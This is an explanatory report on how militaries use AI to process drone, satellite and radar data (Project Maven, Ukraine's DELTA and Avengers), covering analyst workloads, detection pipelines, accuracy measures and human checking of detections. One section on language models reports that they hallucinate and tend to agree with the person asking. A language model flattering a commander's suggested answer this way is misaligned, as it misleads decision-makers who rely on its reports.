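# How People Supervise AI That Processes Military Sensor and Drone Data

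## Why there is more sensor data than analysts can watch

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection of information about an adversary or an area by sensors and people. Most sensor output is raw data, such as video, still images, radar returns and recordings of radio traffic. Armed forces use the term processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) for turning this data into usable information and sending it to those who need it. Until about 2017, people did nearly all of this work by eye and by hand. The United States, Ukraine and NATO have since given much of the initial work to software, because the number of sensors had grown far faster than the number of analysts.

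The software's basic product is a detection, a report that an object of a given type, such as a truck or a person, appears at a given place in the data. In validation, a person checks the detection and accepts, corrects or rejects it. A supervisor is anyone who checks or directs the software's work, whether a junior analyst at a screen or the officer who runs the room.

### What each sensor yields

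Full-motion video is continuous video from a drone or aircraft. Because it shows movement, analysts could rewind the recording after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq to find out who had planted it and where that person had come from (Allen, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2017). However, it covers only a small area. According to *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by the US research institute RAND, the cameras on the Predator and Reaper drones delivered 30 frames a second, in colour by day and in infrared at night, but covered only tens or hundreds of square metres at a time. They were nicknamed "soda straws". Wide-area cameras cover more ground at a lower frame rate. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began to put on Reapers in 2011, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second and was to supply ten or more separate video windows, each roughly equal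 to one soda straw.

Satellites take still images of much larger areas. They are the main source of geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is intelligence drawn from imagery and other data tied to a place on the Earth. In 1960, the first successful mission of Corona, an American spy satellite, dropped its film by parachute for an aircraft to catch, and President Eisenhower saw the pictures six days later. Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described this in a 2017 speech, which the agency published as *Small Satellites Big Data*. By then, the company Planet had 190 small satellites in orbit and was close to photographing the whole Earth every day.

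Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar builds a still image from reflected radio waves, while moving-target radar detects moving vehicles. The still image looks little like a photograph, and US Air Force major Hollock (2017) noted in *Flexibility Versus Expertise* that trained readers can point out changes in one that other analysts miss. Hyperspectral sensors record hundreds of bands of light beyond the visible range, and the analyst reads the signatures of materials instead of a picture. These sensors can reveal opium crops, camouflage or a hidden bomb.

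Signals interception picks up radio, telephone and radar transmissions. It can reveal the location of a transmitter, the identity of its user and sometimes the content of a message. Ground sensors cover only one spot, but do so for weeks. They include fixed cameras, ground radars, and seismic or acoustic devices that register a passing vehicle.

Radar may show that something moved along a road at night, but not what it was. Video may show a truck but not who is in it, and an intercepted call may supply an occupant's name. Combining such reports into one picture is called fusion. Analysts did this themselves before software took over part of the job.

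### A shift at the screen

The US Air Force ran its PED through the Distributed Common Ground System, a network of ground sites that by 2017 had 27 locations and 5,400 people, according to Hollock. A Reaper over Afghanistan had a launch crew nearby, a pilot and a camera operator in Nevada or elsewhere in the United States, and analysts at a separate ground site. The drone collected video, and the network carried it to the ground site and put it into viewable form (processing). Analysts then worked out what it showed (exploitation) and sent the result to the unit that requested it (dissemination).

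The Air Force assigned a crew of analysts to each aircraft. RAND describes a standard crew of seven for each video feed, though three or four was more typical in practice. One analyst kept "eyes on", watching the video without a break. A second communicated with the pilot, the camera operator and the troops on the ground, mostly by typed chat. Analysts were commonly in a dozen chat rooms at once. A third person ran the crew.

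The analyst's work varied from day to day. On a "pattern of life" mission, the drone could circle one compound for an entire shift while nothing happened, and the analyst had to learn the place well enough to notice a change. On another day, the same analyst might follow a fleeing suspect or support troops under fire, reporting by the second and producing annotated images within minutes. Predators and Reapers also carried weapons, so before a strike, according to Hollock, the analyst had to warn the pilot of any civilians at risk and any possible breach of the law of armed conflict. Analysts of still images on the same floor worked at a steadier pace. They received one image at a time, researched the site's history, consulted colleagues and wrote a report that was seldom needed immediately.

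Much of the remaining work was clerical. Allen describes people counting cars and individuals on screen and typing the totals into PowerPoint or Excel. RAND's researchers watched an analyst hand a colleague a sketch on a yellow sticky note to show which screenshots belonged in a report. Analysts also validated each other's observations before there was any software to validate. At a site in Kansas, the crew had wired in a TiVo, a household video recorder, to replay the feed 20 to 30 seconds late on a large wall display. When one analyst called out an incident, another could confirm it on the delayed feed.

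### How much data there is

The best-known figures measure different things. Frank Whitworth, the second NGA director after Cardillo, said in May 2025 that the agency held more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud, where a petabyte is a million gigabytes (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). That figure gives the size of an archive built up over years, but not how much of it anyone has examined.

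The satellite company Maxar provides a better measure of the daily load. Its chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). At that rate, keeping up with one company's satellites would take 85 × 365, or about 31,000, analysts. Cardillo estimated in 2017 that NGA would need eight million analysts to go through by hand the imagery it expected over the next 20 years. Breaking Defense (2017) limits this estimate to commercial satellite imagery, and Federal News Network reported six million. Neither number was a hiring target, and both are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

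The largest recent figure for video comes from DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, which carries drone video and runs automatic detection on it. In mid-2026 it carried more than 75,000 video streams a day, and troops added more than eight million objects a month to its digital map, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day*. Hollock's figure for the US Air Force in 2017 was more than 30,000 hours of video a month. If the average Ukrainian stream lasts an hour, DELTA carries about 75 times as much video.

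It is harder to establish how much of the earlier American video went unwatched. Allen wrote in 2017 that most of the sensor data was never looked at, and that a team working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of what one drone collected. A CSIS explainer likewise reports that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed day and night with no one reviewing the video, but Allen co-wrote it, so the two accounts are not independent. RAND, writing in 2012 about the Air Force alone, found that Air Force analysts had to watch all the motion imagery collected. These accounts could both be true if the Air Force watched the video from its big drones and much of the unwatched video came from elsewhere, such as other services' small tactical drones, but no public count shows whether this was the case.

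### A staffing example

DELTA's 75,000 streams make it possible to work out what full human viewing would cost. The ministry does not give their length, so assume one hour each. Assume also that one person watches one stream at a time, and that a shift contains six hours of actual watching once breaks, handovers and reports are taken out. Then:

75,000 streams × 1 hour ÷ 6 hours per person = 12,500 people on duty every day.

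The number of people needed is proportional to the length of the streams. Streams of 15 minutes each would need 3,125 people, and streams of two hours would need 25,000. People also need days off, so filling the 12,500 posts for one-hour streams every day takes 17,500 people working five-day weeks. These figures exclude the people who talk to the troops, write up the findings or run the crew.

American practice gives a much higher number. The Air Force's standard, which allowed for leave, illness and full crews, was 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock patrol. Seventy-five thousand hours a day equals 3,125 cameras running nonstop, which would need 93,750 analysts at 30 per camera. With the smaller crews the sites actually used, the total would be about half that.

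One way to cover more footage with the same number of analysts is to give each person several screens. RAND advised against this, citing British prison research from the early 1970s in which volunteers watched staged footage of prison grounds and pressed a button whenever they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 percent with four or nine screens, and 64 percent or less with sixteen. The best length for a viewing session was about an hour. In one test, the share of incidents caught fell from 71 percent in the first hour to 62 percent in the second, so it is optimistic to assume six hours of good watching per shift.

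### Why hiring more analysts was not enough

Allen wrote that the Pentagon had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years and still fell behind. A new camera costs little compared with the aircraft that carries it, but each added camera view needed its own crew. RAND projected that wide-area sensors would raise the number of views from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, 3,900 views would have needed 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force.

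RAND called the figure of 117,000 analysts a fictitious "scare number" and pointed out that realistic crew sizes would halve it. General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, left out that caveat when he told a conference that RAND had found a need for more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It* takes its title from his conclusion that machines should do the work. That conclusion still holds after the correction, because half of 117,000 is more than ten times the staff of the entire ground network in 2017.

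Analysts also take a long time to train and are hard to retain. By Hollock's count, an airman needed 44 weeks of training before watching drone video unsupervised, much of it on still-image skills that the job hardly used. The sites ran day and night, and analysts had no recovery period like the one that follows a deployment abroad. Hollock cites a 2012 dissertation that found burnout rates similar to those of air traffic controllers, with tedium contributing as much as overload, and adds that many analysts chose not to re-enlist. Most sites later cut video crews' shifts from 12 hours to 8, which was probably good for the analysts but meant that each screen needed three crews a day instead of two.

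Analysts also lost time to gathering data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the Pentagon's first large effort to automate this work, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that before the new software "97 percent of the time was just to get the damn data together", which left 3 percent for analysis. Sensors stored their data in incompatible formats, and analysts carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor was speaking from memory and had a stake in automating the work, and his figure cannot describe the "eyes on" analysts, who spent their shifts watching. It fits the people who had to combine several sources. If it is even roughly right for them, a hundred new recruits added about as much analysis as three people working on it full time.

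Reorganisation helped with this second problem. In 2019 the Air Force began moving analysts from crews tied to a single aircraft into teams that could draw on any source to answer a question. It completed the change in 2025. Under the old model, an analyst might be looking at the answer in public sources while "your job was to report on the MQ-9 data" (from the Reaper drone), an officer told Carriere in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*. The new teams waste less effort, but they still cannot watch thousands of cameras.

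### From VIRAT to Project Maven

Attempts to automate the watching predate the current wave of AI. In 2008 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, invited proposals for VIRAT, the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool. VIRAT was meant to let analysts search a video archive for an activity, such as a person digging or a group loading a vehicle, and to alert them when that activity appeared in live video. Airforce Technology reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory later paid the software company Kitware to build VIRAT into an experimental workstation for analysts, with automatic detection of unusual events.

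These tools did not relieve analysts' workload. In 2012, RAND judged that automatic recognition was not yet ready to replace human viewing. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) recommended that software instead direct analysts to the significant frames, starting with simple methods such as subtracting the unchanging background.

Project Maven began in April 2017. It grew out of a $120,000 demonstration, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. A start-up trained a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, to approve the project with Cukor in charge. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start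 with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting objects in drone video seemed to qualify. The team started with six members, and people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first models.

In 2017, Cukor said he hoped one analyst would do two or perhaps three times as much work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Aims to Extract Objects From Imagery With New Algorithms*. That aim was modest compared with the more than sixtyfold rise in camera views that RAND projected. Tripling output helps a crew that is slightly behind, but closing a gap that large requires software to filter out data that no person will ever look at, so the software's misses matter as much as its false alarms.

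The first algorithms reached the field by December 2017. That month, Allen reported strong praise from users and called the project's success incredible. Manson's later interviews, as Kraus recounts them, were less favorable. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They gradually accepted it with help from a contractor, even though more than half of its detections were still wrong. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Manson's account is safer to rely on because it draws on years of hindsight and hundreds of interviews, while Allen wrote within weeks of the first deployment.

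Google supplied some of the early algorithms. In 2018 its employees protested when they learned of the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract, which ran out in 2019. The Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms for a time, with another firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020. From 2018 Palantir, a data-integration company, was one of several organisations that built prototypes of a single platform for viewing the video, the detections and other data together. Palantir's version won and became the Maven Smart System (MSS), now the US military's main software platform for viewing fused sensor data and AI detections. Palantir is often described as Google's replacement, but this platform was its main contribution. It addressed Cukor's 97 percent, while the detection models addressed the hours of watching. By 2024 the MSS at US Central Command, which covers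 the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

The MSS is a decision support system, software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. DELTA does the same for Ukraine when it marks a vehicle in a video stream. In both cases people no longer have to watch everything, but they do have to judge the software's output, which is also large. Whitworth said in 2025 that "millions of detects" were arriving at NGA every day. Checking one million at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or six hours each for about 460 people. NGA was already using more AI to sift them.

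## How software turns sensor data into detections

Software processes sensor data in six steps before an analyst sees it. It takes in the data, attaches a time and place, finds and labels objects, tracks them between frames, combines reports from several sensors, and ranks the results for people to review. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can reach the analyst unflagged.

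### Taking in the data and locating it

The software first takes in video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals, each in its own format, and divides the imagery into frames or tiles small enough for a model to process. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of detection model on images of 640 by 640 pixels. A satellite image 30,000 pixels on a side yields about 2,200 tiles of that size. Engineers usually let the tiles overlap, because a truck on a boundary would otherwise appear as two halves that the model may not recognise. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that drone video in Ukraine enters through Vezha, DELTA's module for streaming and analysing video, where a detection system called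 Avengers processes it.

This step can fail because of poor integration with older systems or a lack of computing power. Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia fitted poorly with the older systems already there, which also needed many cybersecurity safeguards. In August 2024, Whitworth said that Maven had begun to slow down because its user numbers had grown while its computing power had stayed at the 2017 level, though ExecutiveGov reports that NGA has since kept up with demand. When a sensor stream arrives late or not at all, the software produces no detections, and the map looks the same as it would if the road were empty.

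The second step takes each frame together with the sensor's clock, position and camera angle, and works out which point on the ground each pixel shows. Over flat ground the geometry is simple:

distance to the point = height × tan(camera angle from vertical)

If a drone is at 3,000 metres with its camera tilted 60 degrees from vertical, the camera is pointing at a spot 5,196 metres away horizontally. If the true angle is 61 degrees, the spot is 5,412 metres away, so a one-degree error puts the detection 216 metres off. With the camera pointing straight down, the same error moves it 52 metres. Hills add further errors unless the software has an accurate terrain model.

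A detection without a precise location is a problem, Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Manson gave Hendrix an example from Afghanistan in 2001, long before Maven. An American team was using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position. They were valid numbers, so nothing about them looked wrong, and the missile hit the team.

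### Finding and labelling objects

In the third step, a neural network takes one frame or tile and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network is a program trained on many labelled examples to match patterns of pixels to labels. Liezenga and colleagues tested two kinds. The YOLO models ("You Only Look Once") predict all the boxes and labels in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. Most versions produce several overlapping boxes for one object and then delete all but the highest-scoring one. This can also delete a correct box when two trucks are parked side by side. The DETR models use a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and predict the final set of boxes directly.

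A model can miss an object, report one that is not there, mislabel a real one or draw the box in the wrong place. How much a wrong label matters depends on the use. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, notes that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson adds that such fine labels need high-quality training data, which is hard to obtain and goes out of date as an adversary modifies its equipment.

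Small objects are also hard to identify. The standard research definition of a small object is one that covers fewer than 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square. If each pixel shows 30 by 30 centimetres of ground, a truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 8 pixels, or fewer than 200. The model has to distinguish the truck from a shed or a shipping container using those few pixels.

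### Tracking, fusion and ranking

The fourth step links the boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames. A typical tracker predicts where each object should appear next and pairs it with the nearest box. Maven's early algorithms in Somalia processed each frame of video separately. According to Manson, the boxes flickered on and off, which distracted the operators, and the algorithms picked up everything in view. If a model finds a truck in 70 percent of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box is missing from nine frames every second, and a tracker can fill those gaps.

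Tracking can also introduce errors. If a truck drives under trees and comes out again, the software may give it a new track and count it twice. It may also swap the identities of two vehicles that pass each other. Manson reports that on small drone boats, sea spray on the lens sometimes interrupted the tracking of a ship. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

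In the fifth step, fusion, software compares reports from different sensors by time, place and type and decides which ones describe the same object. The output is one object on the map with several pieces of evidence attached. Location errors from the second step can cause mistakes here. If a video detection may be 200 metres off, a radar track 150 metres away could be the same truck or another one, so the software may merge two objects or split one. It may also treat two reports drawn from the same video as independent confirmation. On Maven's map, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, potential targets have yellow outlines, while friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones have blue ones. A blue outline may be wrong if the record it is based on is out of date.

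In the last step, the software sorts detections, which determines what people see first. It can sort them by confidence score, type of object, distance from friendly troops, or whether anything has changed. Pierson writes that computer vision has proved its value in two functions, following objects over time and change detection, which compares new imagery with a known baseline and flags the differences. Change detection suits a port or an airbase, where forty parked vehicles may be normal and a forty-first may matter. It works badly if the baseline already included the thing of interest, or if snow has changed the whole scene. Ranking also produces misses that are hard to notice, because the software may find an object but place it 900th on a list when the analyst reads only the first 200 entries.

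### Precision, recall and the confidence threshold

Two measures describe how good a set of detections is:

Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

Recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

Precision is the share of the software's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the software finds. In the example below, the false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles in which the software reports an object.

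Suppose the software searches 1,000,000 tiles, the equivalent of about 450 large satellite images, and 1,000 of them contain a vehicle. Its recall is 70 percent and its false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent. Then:

- correct detections: 1,000 × 0.70 = 700
- missed vehicles: 1,000 − 700 = 300
- false detections: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995
- precision: 700 ÷ (700 + 4,995) = 12 percent

The software correctly classifies 99.5 percent of the empty tiles, but about seven of every eight detections are wrong because empty tiles outnumber those with vehicles by 999 to 1. If 100,000 of the million tiles held vehicles, the same software would produce 70,000 correct and 4,500 false detections, a precision of 94 percent. Precision measured on a test set full of vehicles is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search of mostly empty land.

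Detections can be useful even when only 12 percent of them are correct. At ten seconds each, a person could check all 5,695 detections in about 16 hours, whereas looking at every tile would take about 2,800 hours. However, the 300 vehicles that the software missed are in the 994,305 tiles it did not flag, which nobody has a reason to open.

The confidence threshold is the score above which a detection is shown to a person. Lowering it brings in more real objects and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The rates in this table are invented to show the pattern, with the example above in the middle row:

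| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Found | Missed | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 2% | 850 | 150 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Medium | 70% | 0.5% | 700 | 300 | 4,995 | 12% |
| High | 50% | 0.05% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The right row depends on the consequences of an error. A unit searching for a missile launcher that could fire within the hour may accept 20,000 false detections to find another 150 real objects, but a unit with only two analysts on duty cannot. When Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) labelled training images automatically in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, they kept boxes that scored above 0.35. This worked because they had time to correct false or missing boxes by eye. Pierson finds that American intelligence agencies have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

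A second sensor can improve the ratio of correct to false detections. Suppose a radar with the same error rates covers the same tiles, and the software reports a vehicle only where both sensors agree. The 700 correct detections fall to 490 and the 4,995 false ones to 25, so precision rises from 12 to 95 percent while recall drops to 49 percent. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. A wooden decoy may fool only the camera, but one with metal parts may fool both sensors.

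A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Air Force Times attributes these numbers to Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, who called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Changing the threshold would not fix such a model, because its wrong answers score as high as its right ones.

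### What Avengers' 70 percent measures

The most widely quoted score for a military detector is for Avengers, which detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video and takes 2.2 seconds per item, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. This figure is recall, but RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Delta AI becomes a digital weapon* calls it "recognition accuracy", which a reader could easily take to mean that 70 percent of the boxes are right. The ministry's announcements give neither a precision nor a false-alarm rate. The published figure is consistent with users seeing one false box for every ten correct ones, or ten false boxes for every correct one.

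Recall also depends on how people counted the real objects. Normally they watch test footage and label all the equipment they can see, and the software's recall is the share of those items that it finds. A gun hidden so well that the labellers missed it does not count against the software. The ministry does not describe its test, but if it worked this way, Avengers finds less than 70 percent of all equipment.

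The 70 percent figure has stayed the same while its description has changed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* applies it to vehicles and equipment. In October 2025, the Ukrainian minister Denys Shmyhal gave it as 70 percent of "unique" equipment units, which suggests that a tank counted once however many frames it appeared in. Kohanets reported in *AI-Powered Battle Network* that night detection was still in development. By August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* had widened the claim to 70 percent of all enemy targets, by day and night, and the training data included infantry. People are smaller than vehicles and harder to see, so 70 percent on this wider task would be an improvement, but the ministry may equally have reused the earlier figure.

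The speed figure is equally imprecise. Shmyhal called 2.2 seconds the average, but the wording on Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, is "in as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make it the best case. Either is fast enough for a person watching live video, since a vehicle usually stays in view longer than that.

The August release also says that the software processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. DELTA's 75,000 streams a day come to about 2.25 million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both cases, automatic detection runs on roughly one stream in twenty, and the rest go unwatched unless people watch them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reports how many detections the system made but not how many were wrong, so readers can tell little about its accuracy.

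### Maven's published accuracy

The most often quoted accuracy figures for Maven are about 60 percent for the software, 84 percent for human analysts and below 30 percent for the software in bad weather or poor visibility. They come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, Manson's "AI Warfare Is Already Here", so they describe the system as it was at least two years ago, although Air Force Times gave them in the present tense in March 2026. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises the same report and adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data came largely from deserts.

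Neither account makes clear whether "correctly identified" refers to recall, to precision or to choosing the right label for an object already found. The comparison with analysts is still meaningful if both worked from the same images and were scored the same way. In that case, analysts missed or misjudged 16 of every 100 objects, and the software 40. The error rate that Kraus gives for Somalia, an earlier and rougher indication, puts precision below 50 percent.

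Neither NGA nor the Pentagon appears to have published a newer percentage. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the ways Maven has helped military commands. If the human benchmark were still 84 percent, that would be a gain of at least 24 points. But NGA names no benchmark, object type or weather, and it is unclear from the wording whether the models have reached that level or are approaching it. The models have probably improved a lot since Somalia, given eight years of new data and better networks.

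### Why weather, camouflage and new terrain lower accuracy

A detection model learns whatever patterns separate the labelled objects from everything else in its training images. Some of these patterns are reliable, such as the outline of a turret, but others are shortcuts that happen to work in those images, such as a dark shape on pale sand. When the setting changes, the shortcuts stop working. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift, even when the model has not changed.

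Stein and colleagues measured how camouflage affects detection. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types, then tested it on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They used mean average precision, which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall, then over the vehicle types. A score of 100 would mean the model found and correctly labelled every object with no false alarms. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and foliage lowered the score to 54.1 and netting to 60.4, because both break up the vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral covers, which change the surface but leave the shape largely intact, lowered it only to 75.4.

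They then tried to recover the lost score without training the detector on any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They used an image-editing model to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, and a detector trained on the mixture scored 69.9. Drawing plain black bars across the vehicles instead raised the score to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from practice with half-hidden objects. The best method recovered less than half of the loss. The photographs were also close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was usually easy to see and the difficulty was telling one type from another. With drone images, the software must first detect that an object is present.

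Digital State claims that Avengers detects camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but it gives no detection rate, so Avengers could still miss most of them. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting on drones captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He was not speaking of Avengers, so both statements can be true, but his is a more useful guide to the front line, where hiding equipment is routine.

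Weather changes the image the model receives. Fog and rain reduce contrast, and snow covers both the vehicle and the background the model learned. Infrared cameras depend less on visible light, but switching to them does not remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points out that infrared drone datasets also differ in altitude, viewpoint, time of day and weather, and that a model trained on one may do poorly on another.

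New terrain changes many conditions at once. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of detecting surface landmines from drones and ground robots, lists soil texture, vegetation, shadows, slope, season and camera viewpoint among the differences that can arise between a test site and the place of use. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said the American models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The team gathered new satellite images and retrained the models overnight, and the models began to find the tanks in the long column heading for Kyiv.

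Liezenga and colleagues tested how well models perform without such retraining. They ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that no outside developer could have used for training. The best average precision was 29.3 percent, although the models only had to tell people from vehicles. No model reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised one model's score on aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1 percent, but lowered its score on ground-level footage from 26.9 to 18.9 percent.

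These scores make the model look worse than it is. Average precision falls with false alarms and badly placed boxes as well as missed objects, so a score of 29 percent does not mean that the model found 29 percent of the objects. The researchers found that a model had detected some tanks but left the gun barrel out of the box. If the barrel takes up a quarter of the labelled box, the overlap is about 75 percent. The lenient measure requires 50 percent, so it counts the detection as correct. The stricter measure partly penalises it, though the missing barrel would hardly matter to an analyst. Moreover, Avengers learned from five million labelled frames of real combat footage. The test is therefore better evidence that military training data matters than of how well a fielded system performs.

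### What language models add, and what they get wrong

The detectors described so far can produce thousands of boxes, which are hard for people to read. Language models, which work with text and can answer questions in ordinary language, are now used to process this output. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which another company's AI system supplied detections to the MSS, and users could then question an AI assistant about them. An officer could ask which bridges had seen more military traffic this week than last, and the assistant would search the stored detections and write an answer. Previously, an analyst would have had to write that query by hand or count the detections.

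According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 with them. CSIS, citing an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, reports a fivefold increase in targeting speed. Both figures come from Manson's reporting, so they don't independently confirm each other, and neither measures accuracy. If precision stays the same, a system that processes five times as many targets also passes on five times as many false ones.

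Language models also repeat the errors in the detections they work from. If an officer asks how many vehicles are in the area from the earlier example and the model counts the detections, it will answer 5,695. The true number is 1,000, and 300 of those are missing from the data. An analyst looking at a map might notice low scores or boxes scattered over a rock field, but a sentence giving the total omits those clues unless someone has designed the system to include them.

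Other errors come from the language model itself. Manson told Bateman that language models hallucinate, producing claims their data does not support, and that their answers tend to agree with the person asking. This tendency to agree is a problem in intelligence work because a commander who asks whether the enemy is massing near a village is suggesting an answer, and several thousand noisy detections will nearly always contain something to support it. A model can also misread the question, for instance by using the wrong time zone for "yesterday", and give an accurate answer about the wrong period.

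Manson mentions one safeguard, which is to have the model check its own answer before showing it. This can catch a total that does not match the records, but if the model has only the list of detections and not the images, it cannot catch a false detection, because false and true entries look the same. A person can compare a single box with the image in seconds. Checking a statement that traffic over a bridge has doubled in a week takes longer, because the statement may rest on 2,000 boxes. The person has to open a sample of frames from both weeks, including some in which the software found nothing.

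## What a person does when checking a detection

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps checked a detection during an exercise in North Carolina. Software scanned satellite images, picked out a tank and displayed a request for confirmation. After the soldiers confirmed that it was a tank, the system sent a fire order to a rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes this account from Bloomberg.

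A person checking a detection has to decide whether the software labeled the object correctly, whether the object is still there, and what it means. In North Carolina, only the label was in doubt, because the tank was a decommissioned vehicle used as a practice target. In a war, answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A missile launcher may have driven away an hour before the software correctly labels it, and a real howitzer that is still in place may already have been destroyed.

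### The map and its sources

The MSS shows satellite images, drone video, friendly positions and detections as layers on a single map, and the user switches them on and off. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, called it "essentially an overlay" in Pigman's *AI at war* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS that the same work used to take "eight or nine systems". Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September the number of systems previously needed was given as "six, eight, ten".

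The 179 data sources that fed the map at US Central Command in 2024 went well beyond cameras. Manson told Bateman that they could include intercepted signals and even public sources, with the right authorization. Even with that many sources, few may cover the same place at the same time. To check a barn on a particular afternoon, an analyst may have only one satellite image.

Two people checking the same detection may see different evidence. The MSS can restrict data and change the interface based on a user's role or clearance, as Probasco explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). This let NATO officers join an American exercise in 2023. But an allied officer could see a box on the map without seeing the intercept that made an American colleague doubt it.

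The MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the last two figures at a conference and linked the growth to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

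These counts include many users who never check a detection. Marines, for example, also use a Maven application to file routine situation reports. No published data show how many of the 100,000 users review the software's output and how many only read the result.

### From the alert to the three answers

Broad Area Surveillance Targeting (BAS-T) is the part of Maven that searches satellite images for military equipment. Suppose it marks a missile launcher beside a barn. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the 18th Airborne Corps, writes in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that once BAS-T has processed an image, its detections appear on a live MSS layer that the whole staff can see. The imagery analysts and the artillery's intelligence officer therefore see the launcher detection at the same moment, before anyone has validated it.

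The analyst first opens the image under the detection box. The marker's design affects how much of the image the analyst can see. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's users in Somalia had to choose between marking a person with a box around them and a blob on top of them. A blob could hide an object on the person's shoulder, which might be the weapon the analyst was looking for.

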